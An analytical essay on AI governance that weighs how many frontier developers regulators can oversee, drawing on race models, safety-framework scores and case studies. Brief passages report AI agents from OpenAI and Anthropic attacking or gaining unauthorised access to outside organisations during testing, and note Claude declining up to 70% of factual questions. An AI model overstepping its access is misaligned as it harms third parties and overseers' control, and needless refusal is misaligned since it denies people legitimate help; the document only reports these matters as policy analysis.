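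Inspecting a developer takes skilled people and access to private systems. In summer 2026, two researchers, one from the evaluation group METR and one from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, spent three weeks reviewing one internal system at OpenAI (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*). At that rate, reviewing the same kind of system at twelve developers would take 72 person-weeks, or about a year and a half of one person's time.

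Any large government could pay for that, but it would have more trouble finding people who know enough and whom developers will let into their systems. METR and Redwood provided all three people who spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Earlier in the year, METR had sent one of them to Anthropic for three weeks (METR, 2026).

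The European Union's AI Office enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission, which runs the office, says the office has more than 125 staff, but these include lawyers and administrative assistants. Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small and the supply of qualified independent evaluators as even smaller. ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) reports that the Commission appointed a panel of 60 outside experts to help.

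Governments also compete for the same people. Britain's AI Security Institute started with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's budget, and at least two of the office's staff moved there within a year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

A second developer doesn't double the work, because regulators can reuse some of it. If *F* is the work of designing tests and *v* is the work of getting access to one developer and running them, then:

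total work for *n* developers = *F* + *vn*

Suppose an inspection takes 40 person-weeks to design and six to carry out at each developer. Inspecting one developer then takes 46 person-weeks, and inspecting four takes 64, only 39% more. The saving is smaller when inspectors examine internal software, because each company builds its own and the inspectors must learn it from scratch.

A more serious objection to having many developers is that the overall danger may depend on the least careful one. If one company releases a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, good safeguards at the other companies do not stop that person.

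### Twelve safety frameworks

Developers differ widely in how much care they promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve companies' policies for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks. The companies promised at a 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish these policies.

The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, adapted 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the company's decisions about them. A framework got 0% on a criterion it did not mention and up to 100% for an exemplary commitment, with firm wording such as "we will" scoring higher than "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more checked the results.

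Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. The median score was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. Some of the criteria come from industries that have managed risk for decades, so low scores were to be expected. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. Anthropic has replaced its policy since the assessment.

The scores measure written promises, and a company may do more or less than it promises. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model, although it had committed in its framework to sharing test results.

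The same scores can support either side of the argument about numbers. Suppose a country's developers were a random selection from the twelve:

| Developers | Lowest score, on average | Highest score, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 19% |
| 2 | 14% | 24% |
| 4 | 11% | 28% |
| 12 | 8% | 34% |

*Calculated from the overall scores that Stelling and colleagues published.*

With more developers, the least careful one is likely to be worse and the most careful one better. If regulators can't change what developers do, the least careful one matters most, so having fewer developers is safer. But if regulators can make every developer match the most careful one, having more developers gives them a higher standard to enforce. Carelessness matters less when a developer's models are too weak to do much harm, so regulators should worry most about careless developers with highly capable models.

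### Comparing developers

A regulator often can't tell whether a company is doing badly because the task is hard or because the company isn't trying. In 1985 the economist Andrei Shleifer proposed a solution, "yardstick competition", for companies that each have a local monopoly. The regulator would pay each company according to the average cost of the others.

Suppose three water companies each spend £100 per customer, and the regulator lets each charge the average of what the other two spend, so no company can raise its own price by being wasteful. At first, each can charge £100. If one cuts its costs to £90, it can still charge £100 and keep the £10 difference. The other two can now charge only £95, so they lose £5 per customer until they cut their own costs.

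An AI regulator could set deadlines in the same way. If two developers take 10 and 20 days to fix a reported safety flaw, the regulator could give a third 15 days. The third developer couldn't get a longer deadline by working slowly or by claiming that a quick fix was impossible.

The framework assessment shows how much a regulator might learn from comparing companies. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would get 54%, three times the median. The gap was largest for governance, where the best practices together would score 75% and the median was 20%. Stelling and colleagues point out that when one company adopts a measure, others find it harder to argue that it is impractical.

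Most of this benefit may come from a few developers. Either Anthropic or OpenAI ranked first in each of the four areas, so a regulator could have learned a lot from those two alone. The others still contributed on particular points. Meta, for instance, gave the best step-by-step description of how a model might lead to a catastrophe.

Comparing developers can't reveal a problem they all share. None of the twelve scored above 10% on looking for previously unknown kinds of risk, and all scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Several frameworks also measure a model's risk relative to competitors' models, so if one developer lowers its standards, others can lower theirs without appearing to take more risk. If regulators use the developers' average as a benchmark, commercial pressure to cut safety work could lower that too.

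Safety is also harder to measure than the cost of water. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, but AI Lab Watch, which used broader evidence, gave them 5% and 20%. If a regulator rewards companies for their rank, the rewards could depend on which measure it chose.

Regulators can make comparison easier by asking every developer for the same information. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice must give the AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. Those that don't sign can expect more requests for information, Christoph writes. The office sent formal requests to more than 30 developers on 29 August 2026, according to Forkast, though other reports say it sent those for OpenAI and Anthropic in October. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million if the developer violates its own framework. This gives developers a reason to follow their frameworks,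 but also to write them vaguely.

### Developers as one another's testers

Developers employ many of the people best qualified to test frontier models. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. In one of OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more but made more mistakes. Neither company had run the other's tests on its own models before, so the tests could expose problems that a model's developer had not thought to look for.

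This kind of testing can grow with the industry. If each developer tests one other, twelve developers need twelve tests and have twelve teams to run them. A new developer adds to the supply of evaluators as well as the demand for them, provided it has a capable safety team.

A competitor has good reason to find faults but also to exaggerate them, and two companies that test each other may agree to go easy on each other. If they use AI models to grade the answers, the grades may favour models similar to the grader. Developers are also unlikely to show competitors their source code or training methods. A regulator could repeat a sample of the tests to check the results, but it would still need its own inspectors to examine whatever developers won't show competitors.

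### When a threat to suspend a model is credible

A developer will take a threat of suspension seriously if it believes suspending the model would do less harm than leaving it in use. Suppose a country gets €100 million of value a day from a model with a fault that will take 30 days to repair. If the model stays in use, the fault will cause €500 million of harm on average.

If users have no alternative, suspension costs €3 billion, so the developer can expect the regulator to back down. If users can switch to another model and lose only a tenth of the value, suspension costs €300 million, and the regulator should go ahead. In this example, the threat of suspension is credible if users would lose less than a sixth of the value by switching.

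The American government's treatment of Claude fits this pattern. Civilian agencies with other models available dropped it within hours or days, while the Pentagon, which had no other model ready for classified work, gave itself six months. The government was acting as a customer, but a regulator would face the same problem if it cut off users who had no alternative. The extra work of installing anything on a classified network may also explain part of the difference.

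A developer can threaten to leave a country rather than obey its rules. This threat gives a sole supplier much more leverage than a developer that customers can easily replace. The European Commission reports that experts who advised the AI Office said Europe's market size and regulatory strength give it substantial leverage, but that Europe needs to improve its own ability to obtain and control frontier models.

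### The European Union's first test

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce its rules on developers of the most advanced models. It can demand information, examine a model, require a developer to reduce risks, or have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing to provide information or access.

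The first test of these powers concerns the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and a similar incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and formally requested more information.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of both companies could begin in December or January. But on 6 December the Commission was still assessing their answers and had not publicly threatened to suspend either company's models.

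The law may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans said it could treat the incidents as failures to assess the risks of internal research. Lawyers dispute that the law reaches that far (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

The Commission's caution is not good evidence that it fears cutting off users. The AI Office describes technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice", and it has had its stronger powers for only four months. Withdrawing a model from the European market also wouldn't stop its developer from testing models internally in the United States, so it would make little sense as a response to these incidents except as a punishment.

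Still, the case shows why counting developers can be misleading. If European companies divided their API spending as Menlo Ventures found American ones did in 2026, other vendors would have to expand as follows to replace a suspended one:

| Suspended developer | Share of spending | Expansion needed from the others |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 31% | 45% |
| Anthropic | 55% | 122% |
| Both | 86% | 614% |

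The regulator might be able to suspend either developer alone if its competitors had enough spare computing capacity. Suspending both would leave most customers without a good replacement, at least for a while. But if both had the same fault, suspending only one would send many of its customers to a model that was no safer. The regulator could suspend them in turn, starting with the one that had the worse fault, while the other made repairs.

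Fines avoid this problem because they don't interrupt the service. Christoph estimates that the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. The Commission can also legally bind a developer to its promises to reduce a serious risk. Both measures could work against a developer that Europe can't do without, unless the developer decides to leave. But neither immediately protects the public from a model that is dangerous to use, so the power to suspend remains important.

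### How financial regulators handle shared suppliers

Financial regulators start with a service that must continue, such as card payments, and ask what would happen if a supplier failed. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) contrasts this with AI rules for checking whether a model is safe and fair. A bank could use an accurate, well-documented model that satisfies every AI rule and still have no way to operate without it.

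Under Britain's critical third parties regime, the Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. It usually acts on regulators' recommendations. Designated companies must manage the risks to their most important services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents, according to the Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)*. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) jointly oversee these companies. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* says oversight covers only the resilience of services to British financial firms. Designation is not a licence or a judgement on the whole company.

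The Treasury made its first four designations in July 2026, choosing the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. In November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026). A parliamentary committee had urged the Treasury in January to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. By mid-November the Treasury had designated cloud providers but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

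Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks and other financial firms to test their technology, report serious incidents and manage the risks from suppliers. That technology includes any AI system that supports a financial service. European supervisors also directly oversee suppliers they designate as critical. Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026) reports that they named 19 in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on that list.

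Amazon, Google and Microsoft also train AI models, but they are on both lists because of their cloud businesses. A bank that uses Claude through Amazon's cloud therefore depends on Amazon, which financial regulators oversee directly, and on Anthropic, which they don't. The bank is still responsible for planning what to do if Claude becomes unavailable.

These regimes limit the regulators' work by choosing suppliers according to how many firms depend on them. A new AI developer with few financial customers would add almost no work until many firms depended on it. British and European regulators also agreed in January 2026 to cooperate, which could spare a supplier from answering the same questions twice. AI regulators could choose developers by number of customers when planning for interruptions, but it would be dangerous to do so when trying to prevent catastrophes, because a developer with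 hardly any customers can still have a model that helps with a serious attack. Safety inspections should depend on what a model can do.

Financial rules also miss some AI failures. They require firms to decide how much disruption each important service can tolerate, which firms often express as a length of time. Shelby gives the example of a bank's lending model that becomes less accurate as the bank attracts a new kind of customer. The model answers every request on time, so the bank records no outage even as its lending decisions get worse. Several suppliers would help only if the bank compared their answers or checked them against later results.

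### When another developer helps oversight

A second developer probably helps regulators most, because it gives them something to compare the first with, a possible outside tester and somewhere to send users during a suspension. The next few developers can add to these benefits, but each adds less than the last and still needs its own inspection. If a regulator can do only four thorough inspections a year, going from four developers to eight means inspecting each one every two years instead of every year.

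A new developer is most useful to a regulator if it reports in the same format as the others and gives inspectors access. Its model should be good enough to replace a suspended one, and it needs the computing capacity to serve the extra customers. Comparing developers achieves little unless the regulator can make the others adopt the new developer's better practices.

A developer is mostly a burden to a regulator if its models could cause serious harm and the regulator can't see how it manages them. Six companies that promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not done so by the time of SaferAI's assessment. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither made the promise nor published a framework. A regulator can still test their public models, but it can learn little about their internal precautions.

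Open-weight models make it easier for a regulator to suspend a competing developer, because users can run their own copies of the open models instead. Outside researchers can also test these models without asking permission. But if one turns out to be dangerous, the regulator can't recall downloaded copies, so it would need to inspect the model before release, when it depends most on the developer's cooperation.

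## Does more competition make developers less safe?

The number of rivals a developer has may affect how carefully it works. A safety race is competition in which developers gain by spending less time or money on safety than their rivals. If extra developers intensify that race, buyers could gain protection against outages while everyone faces a higher risk of catastrophe.

### A model of the race

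*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety.

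A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, while at zero enmity it doesn't care who wins.

Suppose that all capabilities are known, enmity is full, the leader's capability is 0.8 and the second team's is 0.5. If the leader chose complete safety, the second team could win by setting its own safety just below 0.7. The leader would then cut its safety to regain the lead, and the second team would cut its own further. The cuts stop when the leader's safety reaches 0.3, and the leader wins with a 70% chance of disaster. To win from there, the second team would have to give up all precautions, and because that would make disaster certain, it would gain nothing by doing so.

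More generally, let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability and *s* its safety. To overtake, the second team must set its safety just below *s* − Δ, which is also its expected payoff from winning. If it stays behind, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore stops competing when:

*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader reduces safety only as much as it must to win, so its safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

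If capabilities are spread randomly and evenly between 0 and 1, the top team among *n* leads the second by 1/(*n* + 1) on average. At full enmity, the average risk of disaster is therefore *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 67% for two teams, 75% for three and 83% for five.

The model assumes that a winner without precautions always causes a disaster, so these percentages are not forecasts. The change in risk as teams are added is more informative. A lone team would have no competitors and would choose complete safety, so adding a second raises the risk by 67 percentage points, while adding a fifth raises it by only about 3. The model therefore gives a strong reason to prefer one developer to two, but only a weak reason to prefer four to five. It also suggests that ten developers with one far ahead could be safer than two that are nearly level.

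### Enmity and information

The risk changes a great deal with how much teams mind losing and what they know about one another:

| Enmity | What each team knows | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Every team's capability | 67% | 75% | 83% |
| Full | Nobody's capability, including its own | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| Half | Every team's capability | 42% | 53% | 67% |
| Half | Only its own capability | 56% | 63% | 72% |
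| Half | Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 33% | 60% |

*Average risk of disaster, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, with capability between 0 and 1. At full enmity, knowing only its own capability gives the same risks as knowing everyone's.*

With five teams and known capabilities, halving the enmity between teams reduces the risk about as much as removing three teams. Enmity can come from distrust as well as hatred. Even a developer with good motives has a reason to take risks to beat a rival if it expects that rival to misuse a powerful AI.

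Adding teams can reduce the risk when capability matters much more than haste and each team knows only its own capability. If capability ranges from 0 to 4 and enmity is one half, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 3.1% with three. This happens because only weak teams cut corners in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against two opponents than against one.

Armstrong and colleagues found that the race is safest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. That result depends on each team choosing its level of safety only once, without being able to respond to what the others do.

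### When rivals can respond

Developers watch one another's releases and adjust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their development speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

Suppose profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race and by 5% if both advance only as fast as safety knowledge does. Racing adds five percentage points of growth, so both firms do better by holding back if its risk of disaster exceeds about 5% a year. Each may still be tempted to advance alone. In the model, the firms always race when the danger is low and never settle into permanent racing when it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the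 other to do.

In this model, secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can hide its progress can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. This finding is the opposite of the 2013 result and is probably the better guide for developers that release new AI systems every few months. But the model has only two firms. With ten, each would have to watch nine others, and one that kept racing could end restraint for all of them.

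*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies an industry that divides a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety. With more firms, the industry puts more into speed and the risk of disaster rises. Beyond a critical number of firms, they all keep racing even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. UChicago Harris (2026) quotes Dziuda as saying that firms would continue "because other firms are racing." A firm that dropped out would still suffer from a disaster that another firm caused, so it may as well try to win.

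### Fewer developers or a common rule?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares the effects of removing a developer and setting a speed limit for all developers. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time but reduces the developer's chance of winning the market.

| Who sets the pace | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the dangerous period | Risk of catastrophe |
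|---|---|---|---|
| Two rivals | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three rivals | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five rivals | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Common rule, delay of up to a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

*The common rules apply to three developers.*

Gan took the 18 months and 75% for three rivals from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. These figures are assumptions, so only the differences between the rows are results. Going from three developers to two lowers the risk by 22 percentage points, while keeping all three and delaying them by a year lowers it by 28 points. A government that could enforce such a delay would not need to give up a supplier to slow the race.

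When three developers compete, each counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds but bears the whole loss from falling behind. A rule that slows all three removes both problems, because none of them loses ground. Removing one rival only reduces the problems.

Changes that seem helpful can also backfire. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Doubling both uses multiplies the odds of avoiding a disaster by:

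2^(α − θβ)

Here α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with computing power, and θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. If α and β are both 0.5, doubling the computing power used for both safety and performance cuts the odds of a safe outcome by 29% when θ is 2, but raises them by 19% when θ is 0.5. Higher prices for computing power therefore make identical developers safer only if θ is greater than α/β. Nobody has measured θ well for frontier AI.

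In the same model, a large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants, because that developer can take precautions and still win easily. A small subsidy may increase the danger by bringing rivals closer together. Even helping a developer that is slightly more concerned about safety than its rivals often makes the outcome worse.

There is little direct evidence on how people behave in AI development races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play a race game in pairs. In each round, players chose either a safe move of 1 step or an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. The unsafe move paid more immediately but raised the chance of a setback if the player won or tied. Raising the maximum chance of that setback from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often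 players chose the unsafe move, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

Players did respond to each other. In the fullest analysis, an unsafe move by one player multiplied the odds that the opponent would make one in the next round by about 1.8, and players who had fallen behind tended to take more risks. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their main predictions had failed, so the patterns need confirming. Every race had two players, and setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk, so the experiment can't show what a third developer would do or how people treat dangers to the public.

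### Do customers reward safety?

Most race models leave out customers, who might abandon a careless developer. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes the usual reasons companies make safe products: customers pay more for them, accidents damage reputations, and courts and regulators punish negligence. Being first may also be less valuable than the models assume, because later companies can learn from a pioneer's mistakes.

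However, these incentives are weaker for AI than for most products, because customers can't easily tell how safe a complex model is and some accidents mainly hurt other people. Similarly, when a car's brakes fail, the victim may be a pedestrian who didn't choose the car.

In the credit rating industry, more competition coincided with less accurate ratings. Bond issuers choose and pay the agencies that rate their bonds, so they want high ratings, whereas investors want accurate ones. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compared industries where Fitch had gained more of the ratings market with those where it had gained less. Where Fitch had gained more, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting defaults.

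Similarly, drivers want their cars to pass emissions tests, even though the public wants clean air. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett et al., 2013) examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at a higher rate. These garages were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed, which gave them a reason to be lenient.

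A study of English hospitals found the opposite. In 2006 the government began letting patients choose among hospitals, which received a fixed amount for each treatment and so couldn't compete on price. *Death by Market Power* (Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper, 2013) compared changes at hospitals with many nearby competitors and hospitals with few. A 10% lower concentration index was associated with roughly 3% fewer deaths after heart attacks, without higher costs.

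Competition had not always helped the same health service. In the 1990s, when hospitals also competed on price and death rates were not public, Propper and other co-authors found that competition shortened waiting times but increased deaths after heart attacks. Hospitals apparently cut the waiting times their customers could see while letting less visible parts of care get worse.

| Market | What the customer wanted and could judge | Effect of more competition |
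|---|---|---|
| Credit ratings | A high rating | Less accurate ratings |
| Emissions tests | A pass | More lenient tests |
| English hospitals, 1990s | Short waits and low prices | Shorter waits, more deaths |
| English hospitals, after 2006 | Good treatment at a fixed price | Fewer deaths |

Competition among AI developers should improve the kinds of safety that customers want and can judge. A company will notice if a model keeps deleting files or inventing invoices, and it can move to another vendor. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead developers to spend considerably on preventing many kinds of accident. But it also argues that developers neglect research into rare catastrophes, and cites reports of leading companies rushing tests for dangerous capabilities.

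Suppose a safeguard costs £50 million a year and prevents £60 million of harm to customers. A developer may well recover the cost, because customers with a choice of vendors can reward it with their business. If the harm would fall on strangers instead, customers have no financial reason to pay for the safeguard, however many vendors there are. If the safeguard makes the model refuse legitimate requests, some customers will prefer a vendor without it. Legal liability can make the developer take harm to strangers into account, but only up to the value of everything the company owns, which the harm from a catastrophe could exceed.

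### Replacing a vendor that sets limits

A large buyer can also use competition to avoid safety limits. Suppose each vendor has an independent 80% chance of insisting on a particular limit. A buyer with one possible vendor faces that limit 80% of the time. A buyer with five can choose any vendor that doesn't insist, so it faces the limit only if all five do, which happens 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

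The Pentagon had this kind of leverage in its dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* reported that the department was also negotiating with OpenAI, Google and xAI. A senior official said one of the three had already accepted "all lawful use" at any classification level, and a source identified that company as xAI. Executives at OpenAI and Google shared some of Anthropic's concerns. Someone involved in the dispute acknowledged that the dispute was a useful way to set the tone for the other negotiations.

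In a July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Warren (2026) cited reports that officials hoped the department's eight new agreements would push Anthropic to drop its limits. Anthropic kept its limits and lost the work, so the other vendors' willingness to accept broader terms determined what the Pentagon could do with AI.

The strongest argument for the Pentagon's position is that elected governments, rather than company executives, should decide how a country defends itself. Voters can remove a government but not a chief executive, and a vendor may not know enough about a secret operation to judge it. The limits a sole vendor sets could also be mistaken or self-serving, and the buyer would have no way around them.

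That argument is most convincing where a legislature has made a decision. Warren points out that no American law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons. The main restriction is a department directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the department can rewrite it. She also says the department had not given Congress the terms of the new contracts. Where no law restricts a use, a contract term allowing "all lawful use" leaves the choice to the officials who want to use the system.

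Having several vendors also makes it easier for one to defend a refusal. When Claude was the only model on the Pentagon's classified networks, Anthropic's limits could work like a veto. Once the department has alternatives, a company that declines a contract is only choosing its own customers. But its refusal then does little to prevent the use it objects to, so a limit meant to protect the public has to be in law or in every vendor's contract.

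### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic, whose framework had scored highest in SaferAI's comparison, is the clearest recent example of a developer citing competitors when it weakens a safety promise. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had committed since 2023 to pausing training and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

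Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that one company's pause could make the world less safe because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to Futurism, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

In announcing the new policy, Anthropic (2026) cited reasons besides competition: tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had acted slowly, and no company could achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe another problem with the old policy. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare it.

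Under its new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such a model can show they have contained the catastrophic risks, but Anthropic has not yet matched them.

More developers make both situations less likely. In the 2013 race model, the average lead is a third of the range of capability with two teams and a sixth with five. If each competitor independently had a 70% chance of having strong enough safeguards, the chance that all of them did would be 49% with two competitors and 17% with five. The policy includes no promise to delay in a close race against a careless rival, which is the most dangerous case in the model.

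Critics objected to the loss of the pause and to how Anthropic had described it. In the comments on Holden Karnofsky's post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Karnofsky, who led the revision, replied that his own earlier writing had always allowed for escape clauses. From its second version, the old policy did contain such a clause, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection.

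Other commenters pointed to the financial interests of Anthropic's leaders, or said that a company forced to abandon safety measures should campaign much harder for a general pause. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), Chris Painter of METR, who had reviewed a draft, told TIME that Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with AI's capabilities.

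Williams and Freund worried that the change had made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They still came to view the change more favourably, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and preferred an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards, and it agreed to publish a report on its models' overall risks every three to six months, though it still largely judges its own progress.

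The episode shows that a developer can regard competition as a reason to promise less, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would have been more careful without competitors. A monopolist would also have faced ambiguous tests and expensive safeguards. Competitors had also sometimes encouraged one another to do more. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and in May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections against biological and chemical weapons without waiting for anyone else. It said their cost was reasonable. Developers may therefore keep adding safeguards that are cheap enough not to weaken their competitive position, while giving up those that would weaken it.

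According to Fudenberg and Koh, by September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety work could catch up, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had soon voiced support. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established companies. A rule that slows everyone can both make the public safer and keep newcomers out.

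On 29 September five developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising safety controls and audits. Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so each company still gains as much by going faster. Audits could reduce the danger if they led companies to do more safety work. In Gan's model, raising safety research from 5% to 25% of every developer's computing power cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, even though developers use some of the added safety to race faster.

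## One developer, a few or many?

Some researchers would prefer that a single project build the most powerful AI systems. Others want a few closely regulated developers, and still others want as many as possible, including some that publish their models. A shared limit on the pace of development could make it safer without removing any developers, but governments would have to enforce the limit on all of them.

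Much of the debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI). Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how the world might prepare for such systems.

### The case for a single project

The Forethought note tentatively favours one international project with a monopoly on developing AGI. Its main argument is that a developer without rivals can slow down without being overtaken. Even pauses of a few months could be valuable once AI can do AI research, because the project could put many AI researchers to work on safety before going further.

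The plan follows the example of Intelsat, an organisation that governments created in 1964 to run communications satellites. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries essential to making advanced chips: Japan, South Korea, Germany and the Netherlands. Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations unless the project approved.

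Other proposals take CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as their model. Each member country has one vote at CERN, whereas Forethought's plan ties votes to investment. A "CERN for AI" can also mean a shared centre for safety research, which would leave every existing developer in place. If the centre built frontier models and other companies were still allowed to, it would add a developer rather than become the only one.

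Countries outside a single project might keep racing. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, considers a merger of all Western AGI projects. Pooling their computing power could lengthen America's lead over China and give America more time to pause later. But China might merge its own projects in response, and a government that had justified the merger as necessary to beat China would find it politically harder to pause. Bureaucracy could also make the merged project slower than the separate ones.

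The international plan invites China to join in order to reduce this danger. Countries that stayed out would still get a share of the profits and access to some models, as long as they didn't attack members or train very large models without permission. Those that broke these conditions would lose all AI-related trade. China might well refuse to join, since the United States would hold 52% of the votes.

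Advocates also expect one project to guard its model weights better than several could. Under the international plan, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founding member only a part. Suppose five developers each have an independent 10% chance of having their weights stolen. The chance of at least one theft is 41%, so a single project would be safer unless its own chance exceeded 41%. Its chance might be much higher than 10%, because Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project to attract more serious attacks, and earlier ones. A very large project would also have more staff and buildings to protect.

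The last argument for a single project is that it would answer to governments. In the international plan, the United States would hold 52% of the votes and could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founding members. The other eight founders would hold 15% between them, so all nine together would have 67%, just enough to pass a major decision. Any four founders could block one, so America's allies could stop it from deploying a model but couldn't force it to deploy one.

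Those powers would help the allies only if they knew what the project was doing. With no competing developer, few people outside the project would have the skill to check what it told the allies. The plan would also give the leaders of all the founding members access to switches that shut down the project's data centres, though its author doubts that Washington would accept this. The author has become more hesitant about the whole idea since writing about it, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make AI safe.

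### How a small group could seize power

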